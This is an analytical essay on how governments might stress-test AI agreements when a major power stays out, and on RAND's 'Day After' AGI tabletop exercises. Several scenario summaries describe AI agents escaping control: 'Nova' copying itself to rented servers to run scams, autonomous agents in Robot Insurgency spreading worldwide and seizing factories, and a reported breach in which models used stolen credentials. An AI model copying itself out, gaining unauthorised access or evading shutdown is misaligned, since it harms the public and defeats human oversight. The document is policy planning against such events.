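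Getting the same answer under every scenario is a real finding only if at least one scenario could have made that answer fail. A list of emergency contacts at AI companies looks useful in all four scenarios of the alert-system matrix, but in all four, the state that has left still lets its companies take the call. A fifth scenario, in which that state forbids its companies to take the call, would be a harder test of the list than the other four together.

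## Testing what happens when a major power stays out

If a scenario says only that a major power "stays out", the players can't tell what they can still rely on. As with the alert system, the writer has to specify details such as whether the absent state's companies may still talk to foreigners. Governments have refused to join AI agreements in several ways since early 2025, so the writer can take most of these details from real cases.

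### Recent refusals

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, signed it. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A more demanding text might therefore have persuaded the United Kingdom to sign, but it would probably have put the United States off even more.

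The American refusal that November had less to do with AI. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit of the G20, a group of large economies, and declined to join a declaration that dealt partly with AI and data. The country did so partly because of concerns about South Africa, the host, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The other members adopted the declaration anyway. In a scenario based on this case, players shouldn't be able to persuade the absent country to join by rewording the passage on AI.

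In February 2026 the United States reportedly declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report came out without American support.

That September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, and France was also missing at first (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). The leaders left the text open for others to endorse, and a day later 21 countries had endorsed it (Stanciuc,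 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 may be the best model for a scenario, because the US government stayed out while several leading American companies joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

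The copies of the Paris Call differ slightly. The Canadian copy says governments urgently need results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The Dutch copy also omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI, without explanation. An organiser testing an agreement should therefore give every player the same version of the text.

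The signatories took on few duties that a major power's absence could disrupt. On incidents, for example, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The United States has not rejected all AI agreements. In late September, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A realistic holdout therefore has its own agreements to offer, and it may ask some members of the agreement it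 stayed out of to choose between the two.

Organisers should also consider a scenario in which both powers stay out. Neither signed the September appeal or the Paris Call, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) already described a growing split between them.

### Writing the absence into a scenario

Which state is absent affects which parts of an agreement are weakened. If the United States is absent, most of the leading AI companies lie outside the members' jurisdiction. If the United Kingdom is absent, the members lose a large testing institute but few companies. If China is absent, the members can still test the open-weight models that many Chinese developers publish, even if the Chinese government opposes the agreement.

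How the state stays out matters as much. If it never signs, the others can plan around it from the start. If it withdraws, it may take away staff, money or software they depend on. It also keeps the confidential information it received as a member, so the scenario should specify what the agreement allows it to do with that information.

A state that stays in and obstructs can do more harm than one that leaves. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how representatives of 195 governments approve the UN climate science panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and notes that the whole assessment process typically takes five to seven years. A determined government inside such a body can delay or weaken a text, which the absent government could not do in Johannesburg.

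A state that joins an agreement late may want something in return. The United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and signed there 21 months later, but the Paris Call imposes so little that a state gives up little by joining late. A state that joined a binding treaty late might ask the members to reopen the treaty's rules. The scenario should specify the request, since players will otherwise assume that the newcomer accepts all the existing terms.

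Scenario writers easily forget informal contact because officials take it for granted. Bessent's presence at the Paris discussions suggests that a government that stays out may still talk informally. Players need to know whether a duty officer in the absent state would answer the phone at night, and whether that officer is allowed to discuss an incident at one of its companies.

Finally, the scenario needs to give the state a reason for staying out, because the reason determines what could change its mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts people who see a winner-take-all race to superintelligence with people who see ordinary technological competition and little need for coordination. A government that expects a winner-take-all race would want proof that its rival was complying. One that sees only ordinary competition might first need evidence of danger, such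 as a serious incident. If the scenario doesn't say which view the government holds, players may spend the session offering inspections to a government that sees no need for them.

### A stress test in full

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) devised a method that transfers well to international agreements. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five Western Australian universities, made no further changes to the collection, and checked it against 15 scenarios. In each group of three scenarios, an AI system helps a person at the first level, carries out a task for them at the second, and acts with little supervision at the third. The documents contained a usable answer in 16 of 25 cases at the first level, 4 at the second and none at the third. Poudyal uses the term "breakpoint" for the level at which the response first fails.

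Under Poudyal's rules, strength in one part of a response can't compensate for a gap in another, so clear principles don't help if nobody has the authority to apply them. In 50 of the 75 cases, the documents named somebody responsible, but only in general terms and without adequate criteria or procedures for deciding. An agreement that listed contact points but gave them no instructions would fail in the same way. Poudyal did all the coding alone, so the exact counts are less reliable than the approach.

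To apply this to an absent power, suppose that 20 governments have agreed to carry out five functions together. The holdout hosts most of the leading developers, as the United States does. Before marking anything, the organisers write down what would count as success:

- Scientific assessment works if an independent panel reports every year on the risks of the leading models, using evidence less than six months old.
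- Common testing works if the members' institutes can test every leading model before its release and compare their results.
- Incident alerts work if every member hears of a serious incident within a day and learns enough to protect its own networks.
- Rule-making works if the members adopt common rules and the leading developers follow them in the members' markets.
- Verification works if the members can confirm that nobody, including a government, is training a model beyond an agreed limit.

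The organisers then define three degrees of absence. A friendly holdout doesn't sign, but its officials talk to the members and its companies may cooperate. A closed holdout ends official contact and pulls its institute out of joint work, but doesn't restrict its companies. A hostile holdout forbids its companies to cooperate and retaliates against members that enforce their rules. In the table, "weakened" means a function meets only part of its test.

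| Function | Friendly holdout | Closed holdout | Hostile holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Working: the holdout's scientists take part and its companies publish research | Working: official data stop, but published research continues | Weakened: companies tell the panel nothing, and its evidence gets older |
| Common testing | Weakened: only companies that choose to cooperate give access | Weakened: access still depends on each company, and the holdout's institute no longer compares results | Failed: members can test closed models only after release |
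| Incident alerts | Working: officials or companies pass on warnings, though nothing obliges them to | Weakened: companies may warn some members, but the government is silent | Failed: members learn of an incident when it reaches their own networks |
| Rule-making | Working: companies follow the rules in order to sell to members | Weakened: the holdout promotes rival rules, and some companies delay their products | Failed: members stop enforcing the rules for fear of losing AI services they need |
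| Verification | Failed: inspectors can't enter the holdout's data centres | Failed: for the same reason | Failed: for the same reason |

These marks are judgements, and in a real session the reasons for them would be more useful. Scientific assessment holds up well because it needs so little from governments. The first international safety report used only published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data, which Pouget and colleagues list as a limitation. But relying on published sources also makes such a report hard for a holdout to stop. Pouget and colleagues also warn that findings may have little effect without the support of countries such as China and France.

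Verification fails even when the country staying out is friendly, because the test includes government projects. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. That may be right where the host government consents. Without consent, a company could still open its records to auditors, but it couldn't show what its government was doing elsewhere. Satellite images might reveal a large new data centre, but not what its owners were training there.

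Testing, alerts and rule-making all fail somewhere between a closed and a hostile holdout. To find out where, the organisers can raise the pressure in smaller steps:

1. The holdout requires its companies to get a licence before they tell foreigners about incidents or unreleased models, and takes a week over each application. Alerts fail at once, because they have to arrive within a day. Testing only slows down.
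2. The holdout refuses the licences. Testing fails for closed models, although members can still test open-weight ones.
3. The holdout threatens to cut off AI services to any member that fines its companies. Rule-making fails if the members can't replace those services.
4. The holdout bars its scientists from the panel. Scientific assessment suffers but continues.

Alerts therefore fail before testing does, which the table doesn't show. This suggests that the members could make a modest request early, that companies need no licence to warn foreigners about an incident in progress. Even an unfriendly government might agree, because it would want the same warnings from the members. However, if a holdout began with threats, rule-making would fail first, so it is worth running the steps in more than one order.

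### How much computing capacity an agreement would cover

Limits on training achieve little if most of the world's AI computing capacity is in countries that haven't accepted them. One way to estimate an agreement's coverage is to add up its members' shares of that capacity. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15% as of March 2025, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. These figures are rough, because they had data on only 10–20% of world capacity and the shares may have changed since.

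| Who joins | Maximum share of capacity covered |
|---|---|
| Every country | 100% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |

On these figures, the signatories of the September appeal could hold no more than a tenth of the world's capacity between them.

This matters for the entry-into-force clause, which sets the conditions for a treaty to take effect. If the holdout has a share *s* of world capacity, all the other countries together have 1 − *s*, so a treaty that needs members with a share of at least *T* can take effect without the holdout only if *T* is no greater than 1 − *s*. With an American share of 75%, any threshold above 25% lets the United States block the treaty by staying out. China can block it only if the threshold is above 85%.

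The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how such a clause can give one state a great deal of power. It needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, pulled out in 2001. The remaining countries could then reach the threshold only with Russia, which had about 17%, and the protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it. With a 55% clause on AI computing, the other countries could not reach the threshold without the United States, because together they have 25%. They could do so only if the American share fell to 45% or less.

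The United States could meet a threshold of 55% of capacity alone, so the clause also needs a minimum number of states. A minimum number is not enough by itself either. The Council of Europe's convention needs just five ratifications, so no absent power can delay it, but a treaty on training limits with the same clause could take effect among countries that train no leading models. Drafters can instead name the states that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which lists 44 of them, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

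It might be better to let different parts of the agreement start at different times. Assessment, testing and alerts could begin with ten members. Limits on training could wait until the members had 80% of world capacity, which would require the United States but not China. If the United States refused to accept limits while China remained free of them, the drafters could raise the threshold to 90%, which, on the same figures, would require both countries.

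Pilz and colleagues calculate each country's share by where the computers are located. A data centre that an American company runs in Norway counts as Norwegian, although the US government might be able to order the company not to cooperate. An agreement without the United States could therefore cover even less than the table indicates. An organiser can present players with this problem by having the American and Norwegian governments give the company contradictory orders.

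### Two futures with a reluctant power

The Centre for Future Generations' *Diplomacy* scenario describes how reluctant powers might come to cooperate. The full narrative, in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), begins with a summit in 2026. China isn't formally invited, but many Chinese researchers attend and help set up a working group on verification. The American president declines to commit to sharing information with the rest of the G7. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and runs scams, making about $140,000 before its developer, American military hackers and cloud companies shut it down.

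The harm is small, but it changes American policy. The president calls on companies to pause deployment, and at a hurried summit in Washington the governments agree to pool money for safety research. Plans for a UN monitoring agency remain vague. In 2029 the United States and China each agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. They also ban open-source models above a certain size. Neither will stop developing AI internally, because verification technology isn't ready and neither trusts the other.

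Events in 2026 partly test this scenario. After that summer's breach of Hugging Face, the September appeal mentioned AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems, and more governments promised to cooperate. But neither the United States nor China signed that appeal or the Paris Call. A few months is too short a time to refute the scenario, and the fictional incident is more frightening because the AI escapes its developer's control. Even so, an organiser shouldn't assume that an incident will persuade a holdout to take part.

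The two endings of *Diplomacy* test membership in different ways. In *Licensed Utopia*, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. A state that the members had excluded then tries to steal a model from a licensed company. The theft fails, but investigators find that someone has blackmailed two researchers into revealing important methods. The members suspend new licences and tighten security. Designers of an exercise on a holdout should therefore consider possible theft by that state as well as its own AI development.

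In *Unstable Pause*, the United States and China keep a bilateral deal that leaves out most other countries. Because companies can't release their best models, safety institutes outside the United States have to test their ideas on older ones. In 2031 the American president approves a limited twelve-month use of a new system for research, and China does the same within days. The deal weakens even though both major powers are in it. Players who get the holdout to sign early in a session should therefore keep playing to find out whether the agreement lasts.

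In the centre's *Arms Race* scenario, China proposes a bilateral pause in military AI in July 2028 and links it to its own conduct towards Taiwan. The United States refuses, arguing that an agreement without reliable verification would be meaningless. In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. In the other, the two powers settle into a tense standoff and gradually give more authority to an international monitoring group with the EU at its centre. Organisers could build a session around the refusal by stopping the story there. Britain and India are leading the diplomacy at that stage, so players could take their roles and work out what evidence might persuade the United States to reconsider.

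Amadori and colleagues, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), examine what follows if AI advances rapidly and no international mechanism can stop dangerous development. They expect the superpowers to race for an overwhelming advantage until one of them dominates the world, a losing rival attacks first, or people lose control of the AI. In their account, middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it by acting alone, so their safety depends on how the superpowers behave.

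These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that an overwhelming advantage is possible and that governments believe it is. Martin and Kelly (2026) instead argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states that are falling behind often start a conflict, as Amadori and colleagues expect. An organiser can include this disagreement in an exercise by telling one group that the leader will soon be unbeatable and another that any lead will be temporary. If only the first group refuses every agreement, the refusal probably stems from what its members believe about the technology.

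### Whether to go ahead without the holdout

CIGI recommends that when the AI powers won't cooperate, other governments build the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. It also says that avoiding the most catastrophic risks will probably require the participation of every government with jurisdiction over the most advanced companies. So it sees an agreement without them as preparation for one that includes them. The stress test fits this view, because members could develop alerts and testing methods that a latecomer could use as soon as it joined, but they couldn't verify what was happening in its data centres before then.

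Supporters of going ahead argue that the first countries to agree on rules gain influence over the others. The Atlantic Council writes that such norms are hard to change once they are part of institutions and standards, so Washington risks having to follow rules that others wrote. This argument is most convincing for technical standards, which companies build into their products and don't want to change, and less so for the Johannesburg declaration, which is non-binding. The United States was also due to host the next G20 summit and planned to focus on AI there, so it would soon have its own chance to shape the text.

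Countries without leading developers also have some power as customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that they can't regulate a model where a company creates it, but they can influence how companies deploy it and what developers must demonstrate. The study also cites an analyst named Leicht, who argues that these countries' attempts to constrain advanced AI through domestic regulation never had more than a marginal effect and are now counterproductive. Leicht adds that their pursuit of sovereignty may leave them on a "permanent periphery".

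Critics also fear that strict rules will drive developers out of member countries. If the United States is the holdout, most leading developers are already based outside those countries, and the more immediate danger is that they release products late in the members' markets or not at all. In *Arms Race*, the American government threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe during a dispute over export controls and secret AI projects. Whether a company would choose to leave depends on what it earns in those markets and what compliance costs. A hostile home government can change that calculation by fining companies that comply, so the players representing companies need figures for revenue, compliance costs and fines.

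Whether a state signs an agreement is also an imperfect guide to what it will do. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, an ending of the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* scenario, the United States, the EU and China all pass similar laws against publishing large open models, although the latest AI summit draws mostly Western countries. A state that refuses to sign an agreement may still follow its rules domestically, so players should record what the state does separately from whether it has joined.

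An exercise can examine part of the disagreement over going ahead without the holdout. Organisers could run the same incident with two similar groups. In one version, the members started their alert system two years earlier without the holdout, and in the other they are still waiting for it to join. The organisers would then record how long each government takes to learn of the incident and whether the holdout's companies respond when contacted. If the group with the alert system learns of the incident no sooner, that suggests an agreement without the holdout doesn't help its members in a crisis.

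## Rehearsing a sudden AI incident inside one government

A government that receives an alert about an AI incident still has to decide what to do, perhaps before it has spoken to any other government. In RAND's Day After exercises on AGI, players rehearse that decision for the United States. In many of them, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis.

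### Two hours and two turns

Smith and colleagues explain the procedure in their after-action report (the organisers' written account of what players decided, disputed and asked for) on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen people arrive without having prepared. Each takes a post on the committee, such as treasury secretary, and represents its interests, but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it now. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The session then runs as follows:

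1. The organisers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today, apart from changes the organisers specify.
2. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what they want to achieve, which options they have and what each might lead to.
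3. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse but sometimes just in an unexpected direction. The expert briefs the players again, and they discuss what to do now.
4. The facilitator asks the players to look back and judge their first response.
5. In some runs, the players finish by backcasting to what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

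A notetaker records the judgements on which the players' decisions depend, the capabilities they wish they had, and the playbooks, or prepared plans, they would want ready. The notes include needs that players imply without stating. If players keep asking which data centres an attacker has entered and nobody can answer, the notetaker can record a need to find out quickly. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs. Some items in the published lists are therefore the analysts' inferences rather than players' explicit requests.

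RAND kept the sessions short so that it could repeat them. Nobody knows what form an AGI crisis would take, so Smith and colleagues wanted ideas from people with many different backgrounds. Senior officials are also more likely to attend a two-hour session that requires no advance reading. Repetition also helps analysts distinguish worries that come up every time from those of a single talkative player.

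But two briefings and two discussions in two hours leave less than an hour for each turn. That's long enough for players to discover they need a way to shut down infected robots, but not to work out who would be in charge of it.

### The Robot Insurgency

At the start of the scenario, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is behind them. The government considers whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems.

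The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, making small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion.

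| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, so the results reflect the views of think tanks at least as much as those of government. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third group had only one, alongside nine junior analysts. If all four groups raised a point, both people who had worked in government and people who had only studied it thought of it.

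### Attribution decides the response

In every run, the players spent part of the first turn debating who was responsible, because their advice depended on the answer. Smith and colleagues report three main possibilities.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
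| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking the Chinese government to help it shut down networks around the world.

RAND's scenario design partly explains this finding. The first turn included both military action against suspected states and the containment of AI agents, so the players were bound to discuss both. But the conflict between the two responses would arise in any crisis where the main suspect is also a country whose help might be essential.

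Suppose officials must choose between confronting China and seeking its help. They think there is a probability *p* that China is responsible, and otherwise the culprit is a rogue AI. Seeking China's help by mistake would do damage *a*, and confronting China by mistake would do damage *b*. Confrontation then has less expected damage only if *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If officials think a mistaken confrontation would be four times as damaging, because it could start a war, they should be more than 80% sure before choosing it. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two officials who have seen the same intelligence reports can therefore give opposite advice if they judge the damage differently. Better evidence of who is responsible would help by moving *p* clearly above or below both thresholds.

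The calculation leaves out the risks of waiting, which worried the players a great deal. All four groups wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and players said that uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive action. They therefore had strong reasons both to wait for evidence about the first attack and to act before the next one.

One way out is to begin with measures that make sense whoever is responsible, which players called no-regret responses. They identified three:

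- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolate data centres that the attacker may have entered
- make plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

The players found that the government wasn't ready to do much of this. In every run, they questioned whether it could carry out a large shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems but didn't know which those were. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was much less precise than they wanted.

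Foreign companies may have made many of the robots, so even a domestic shutdown could need help from abroad. Two of the groups discussed building shutdown switches into products in advance, but also raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some players wanted physical switches because an infected machine might not respond to an electronic command.

All four groups suggested ways to improve attribution. Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many pointed out that people with these skills work mostly at private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with them.

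The breach of Hugging Face has since given some support to that idea. *Red Kraken*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its own models were responsible and had combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities. A developer that recognises its own system and says so can establish who was responsible faster than any intelligence agency. But governments can't count on this if the developer is hiding the incident, or if somebody is running a copy of an open-weight model.

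### Living with the answer

Once the players learned in the second turn that an AI was responsible, they began asking what it was trying to achieve and whether anyone could communicate with it. Every group wanted to attack it but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, probably including equipment the defenders needed.

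All four groups concluded that cooperation with China would be vital, and they wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI set up before any crisis. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. The two requests are compatible, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they set up their hotline in 1963 while continuing to threaten each other with nuclear weapons. But officials would find it much harder to open a new channel a week after threatening China over Taiwan.

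A back channel also has to work during the attack. Every group recommended measures that required coordination with companies, international partners and civil society, but only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications. A fifth run might have revealed another problem like this.

Two groups discussed the public at length. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, they disagreed about what civilians should do. Some wanted people to help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, much as civilians have taken part in wartime civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government needed a plan for communicating with the public.

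Smith and colleagues planned to rerun the scenario with some players able to attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. This would be a useful test of the main finding. If groups that know who attacked still can't agree on how to deal with China, faster attribution will help less than the first four runs suggest.

### The other scenarios

RAND has published results from several other scenarios. The table covers the four after-action reports with a known number of runs.

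| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What divided or worried the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Who was responsible |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China launches a huge AGI programme, then an American company says it has AGI | Whether China or the technology is the greater danger |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them |
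| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 in total | AI causes severe economic disruption | Whether jobs would disappear faster than governments could respond |

Rich Girven of RAND also named Cyber Surprise in October 2025 as one of the scenarios due to get a report of its own.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, concerns a crisis without an attack. American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has effectively reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

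Players first had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and then whether being first would matter. Those who expected AGI to give its owner a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that would speed up American work but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also thought the government had less time, and wanted to bypass its usual procedures. Players often suggested investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and some discussed giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data.

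The deepest disagreement was over whether falling behind China or the technology itself was the greater danger. Players who feared falling behind wanted to slow Chinese progress or accelerate American progress, while those who feared the technology were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Better intelligence would settle fewer disagreements here than in Robot Insurgency, where investigators can eventually identify the attacker. Two officials could agree on every fact about the Chinese programme and still disagree about how much risk to accept from AI. An adviser preparing for this kind of crisis would do better to debate that question beforehand, because there may be no time once a company asks for help.

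*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with a total of 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about how far to restrict AI models when doing so would hold back science and commerce.

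The highest priority from the exercises was better biological surveillance and early warning. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that containing advanced AI capabilities looked infeasible and that players consistently favoured building resilience, for example by expanding stocks and production of medical countermeasures. This preference makes sense in a scenario where the virus has already escaped and several groups are seeking the technology. Players who faced the same threat two years earlier in the scenario's timeline might put more weight on restricting models.

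Viral Uplift has a wider range of rival states than Robot Insurgency, and it gives the United States a more practical need for allies. If the first patients are abroad, American officials depend on foreign doctors and laboratories to notice them. Early warning also helps with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents that don't involve AI, so the case for it doesn't depend on how the outbreak began.

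The newest results deal least with military matters. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

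If governments are too slow, others may be able to do part of the work. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, used five RAND exercises along with interviews and a review of earlier research to identify what businesses and civil society could do under existing laws:

- AI developers and the companies that use their systems could keep separate risk teams, decide in advance who must hear about a problem, and document why a system is safe.
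- Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business.
- Employers, unions, charities and community groups could retrain workers and give people reliable information.

The second of these can also work across borders, which a Principals Committee might overlook. An insurer or a large customer can demand the same safety evidence from suppliers in several countries, even if one of those countries has refused to sign an agreement. A purchasing rule won't help much in the first hours of a cyberattack, but it could ensure that a supplier already has someone on duty to take calls.

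### From 52 runs to hundreds

RAND began its wider work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges, according to its *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. The player hours Girven reported in October 2025 for 52 runs imply an average of at least 13 players per run.

The programme has grown quickly since then. RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The four after-action reports in the table cover 46 runs. Even if the total is only 200, that is less than a quarter of them. RAND Europe has also used the method with senior officials in three European countries, as Shamir and colleagues describe.

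AI companies have taken up a similar idea. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 on how the industry was preparing for the worst case. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. They expect it within six to twelve months and are preparing in part by educating members of Congress.

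Lawson argues that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Scenario writers treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

This criticism applies only partly to RAND's exercises, since Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical. But the second turn usually makes the scenario worse, and the two groups that discussed the public first wanted to prevent panic. RAND could test whether the format encourages this reaction by giving some groups a second turn in which the damage is smaller than they feared and people help their neighbours. Measures that still look worthwhile after good news would deserve more confidence than those that players request only when rogue machines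 are taking over factories.

### The states that nobody plays

Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against the rogue AI, but nobody represented China. The players had to guess whether the Chinese government would answer a call, believe what American officials told it, or want something in return. An American exercise can reveal what officials expect of China, rightly or wrongly, but not what China would do.

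In the scenario, China might not yet know who was responsible either. The attacks are happening worldwide, so Chinese officials could be holding a similar meeting in which the United States is the main suspect. If an American company had built the agents, an American claim that nobody controlled them would seem self-serving. Chinese officials might also see the lockdown that American players want China to join as an attempt to cripple Chinese industry.

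Another problem with the fixed script is that players' decisions don't change later briefings. A group may recommend a military build-up near Taiwan in the first turn, but a week later it gets the same briefing as a group that recommended restraint. It can then ask China for help without explaining the build-up, which in reality might already have ended any chance of cooperation. RAND's facilitators do ask players to reconsider their first response, but that is much easier than dealing with a government that has reacted to it.

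Allies are also missing, so the players can assume a coalition will form without hearing an allied minister refuse to disconnect a hospital network or ask why Washington waited two days to share its evidence. In Two Moonshots, players who favoured an entente with China never had to say what an ally would gain from it.

A Principals Committee also leaves out parts of the American government, including Congress, which would probably have to approve new powers to shut down privately owned machines or money for backup infrastructure. CSIS ran a tabletop exercise with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Such an exercise can show whether legislators would support measures that players on a Principals Committee take for granted.

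Organisers can deal with some of this within the two-hour format. After the first turn, each player could write down how China and two close allies would respond to the group's advice. Specialists on those countries could mark the predictions before the second turn, and the facilitator could change the briefing to match their assessment. For example, a group that had just sent ships towards Taiwan might learn that China had stopped answering its calls.

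## Rehearsing an incident that several governments must handle together

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company is attacking hospitals in Brazil from rented servers in Ireland. The US government can put pressure on the company, which knows the agent best. The Irish government can order the data centre to switch the servers off. The patients and most of the evidence of harm are in Brazil, but the Brazilian government has the least power to stop the agent because it can disconnect only the machines there.

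An exercise for a single cabinet brings all these powers and facts into one room, but in a crisis that crosses borders they are spread across several governments.

| | One government | Several governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | Agencies report to ministers | Each government chooses which others to tell |
| In what order | Ministers can hear at the same meeting | Close allies often hear first, wherever the victims are |
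| Through which channel | A crisis committee | Diplomats, intelligence services, cyber agencies, AI institutes or the companies themselves |
| On whose evidence | Mostly that of its own agencies and companies | Often that of a foreign developer, or of a government that won't say how it knows |
| Who may order a system stopped | A minister or regulator, if the law allows it | Whoever has authority over the developer or the servers |

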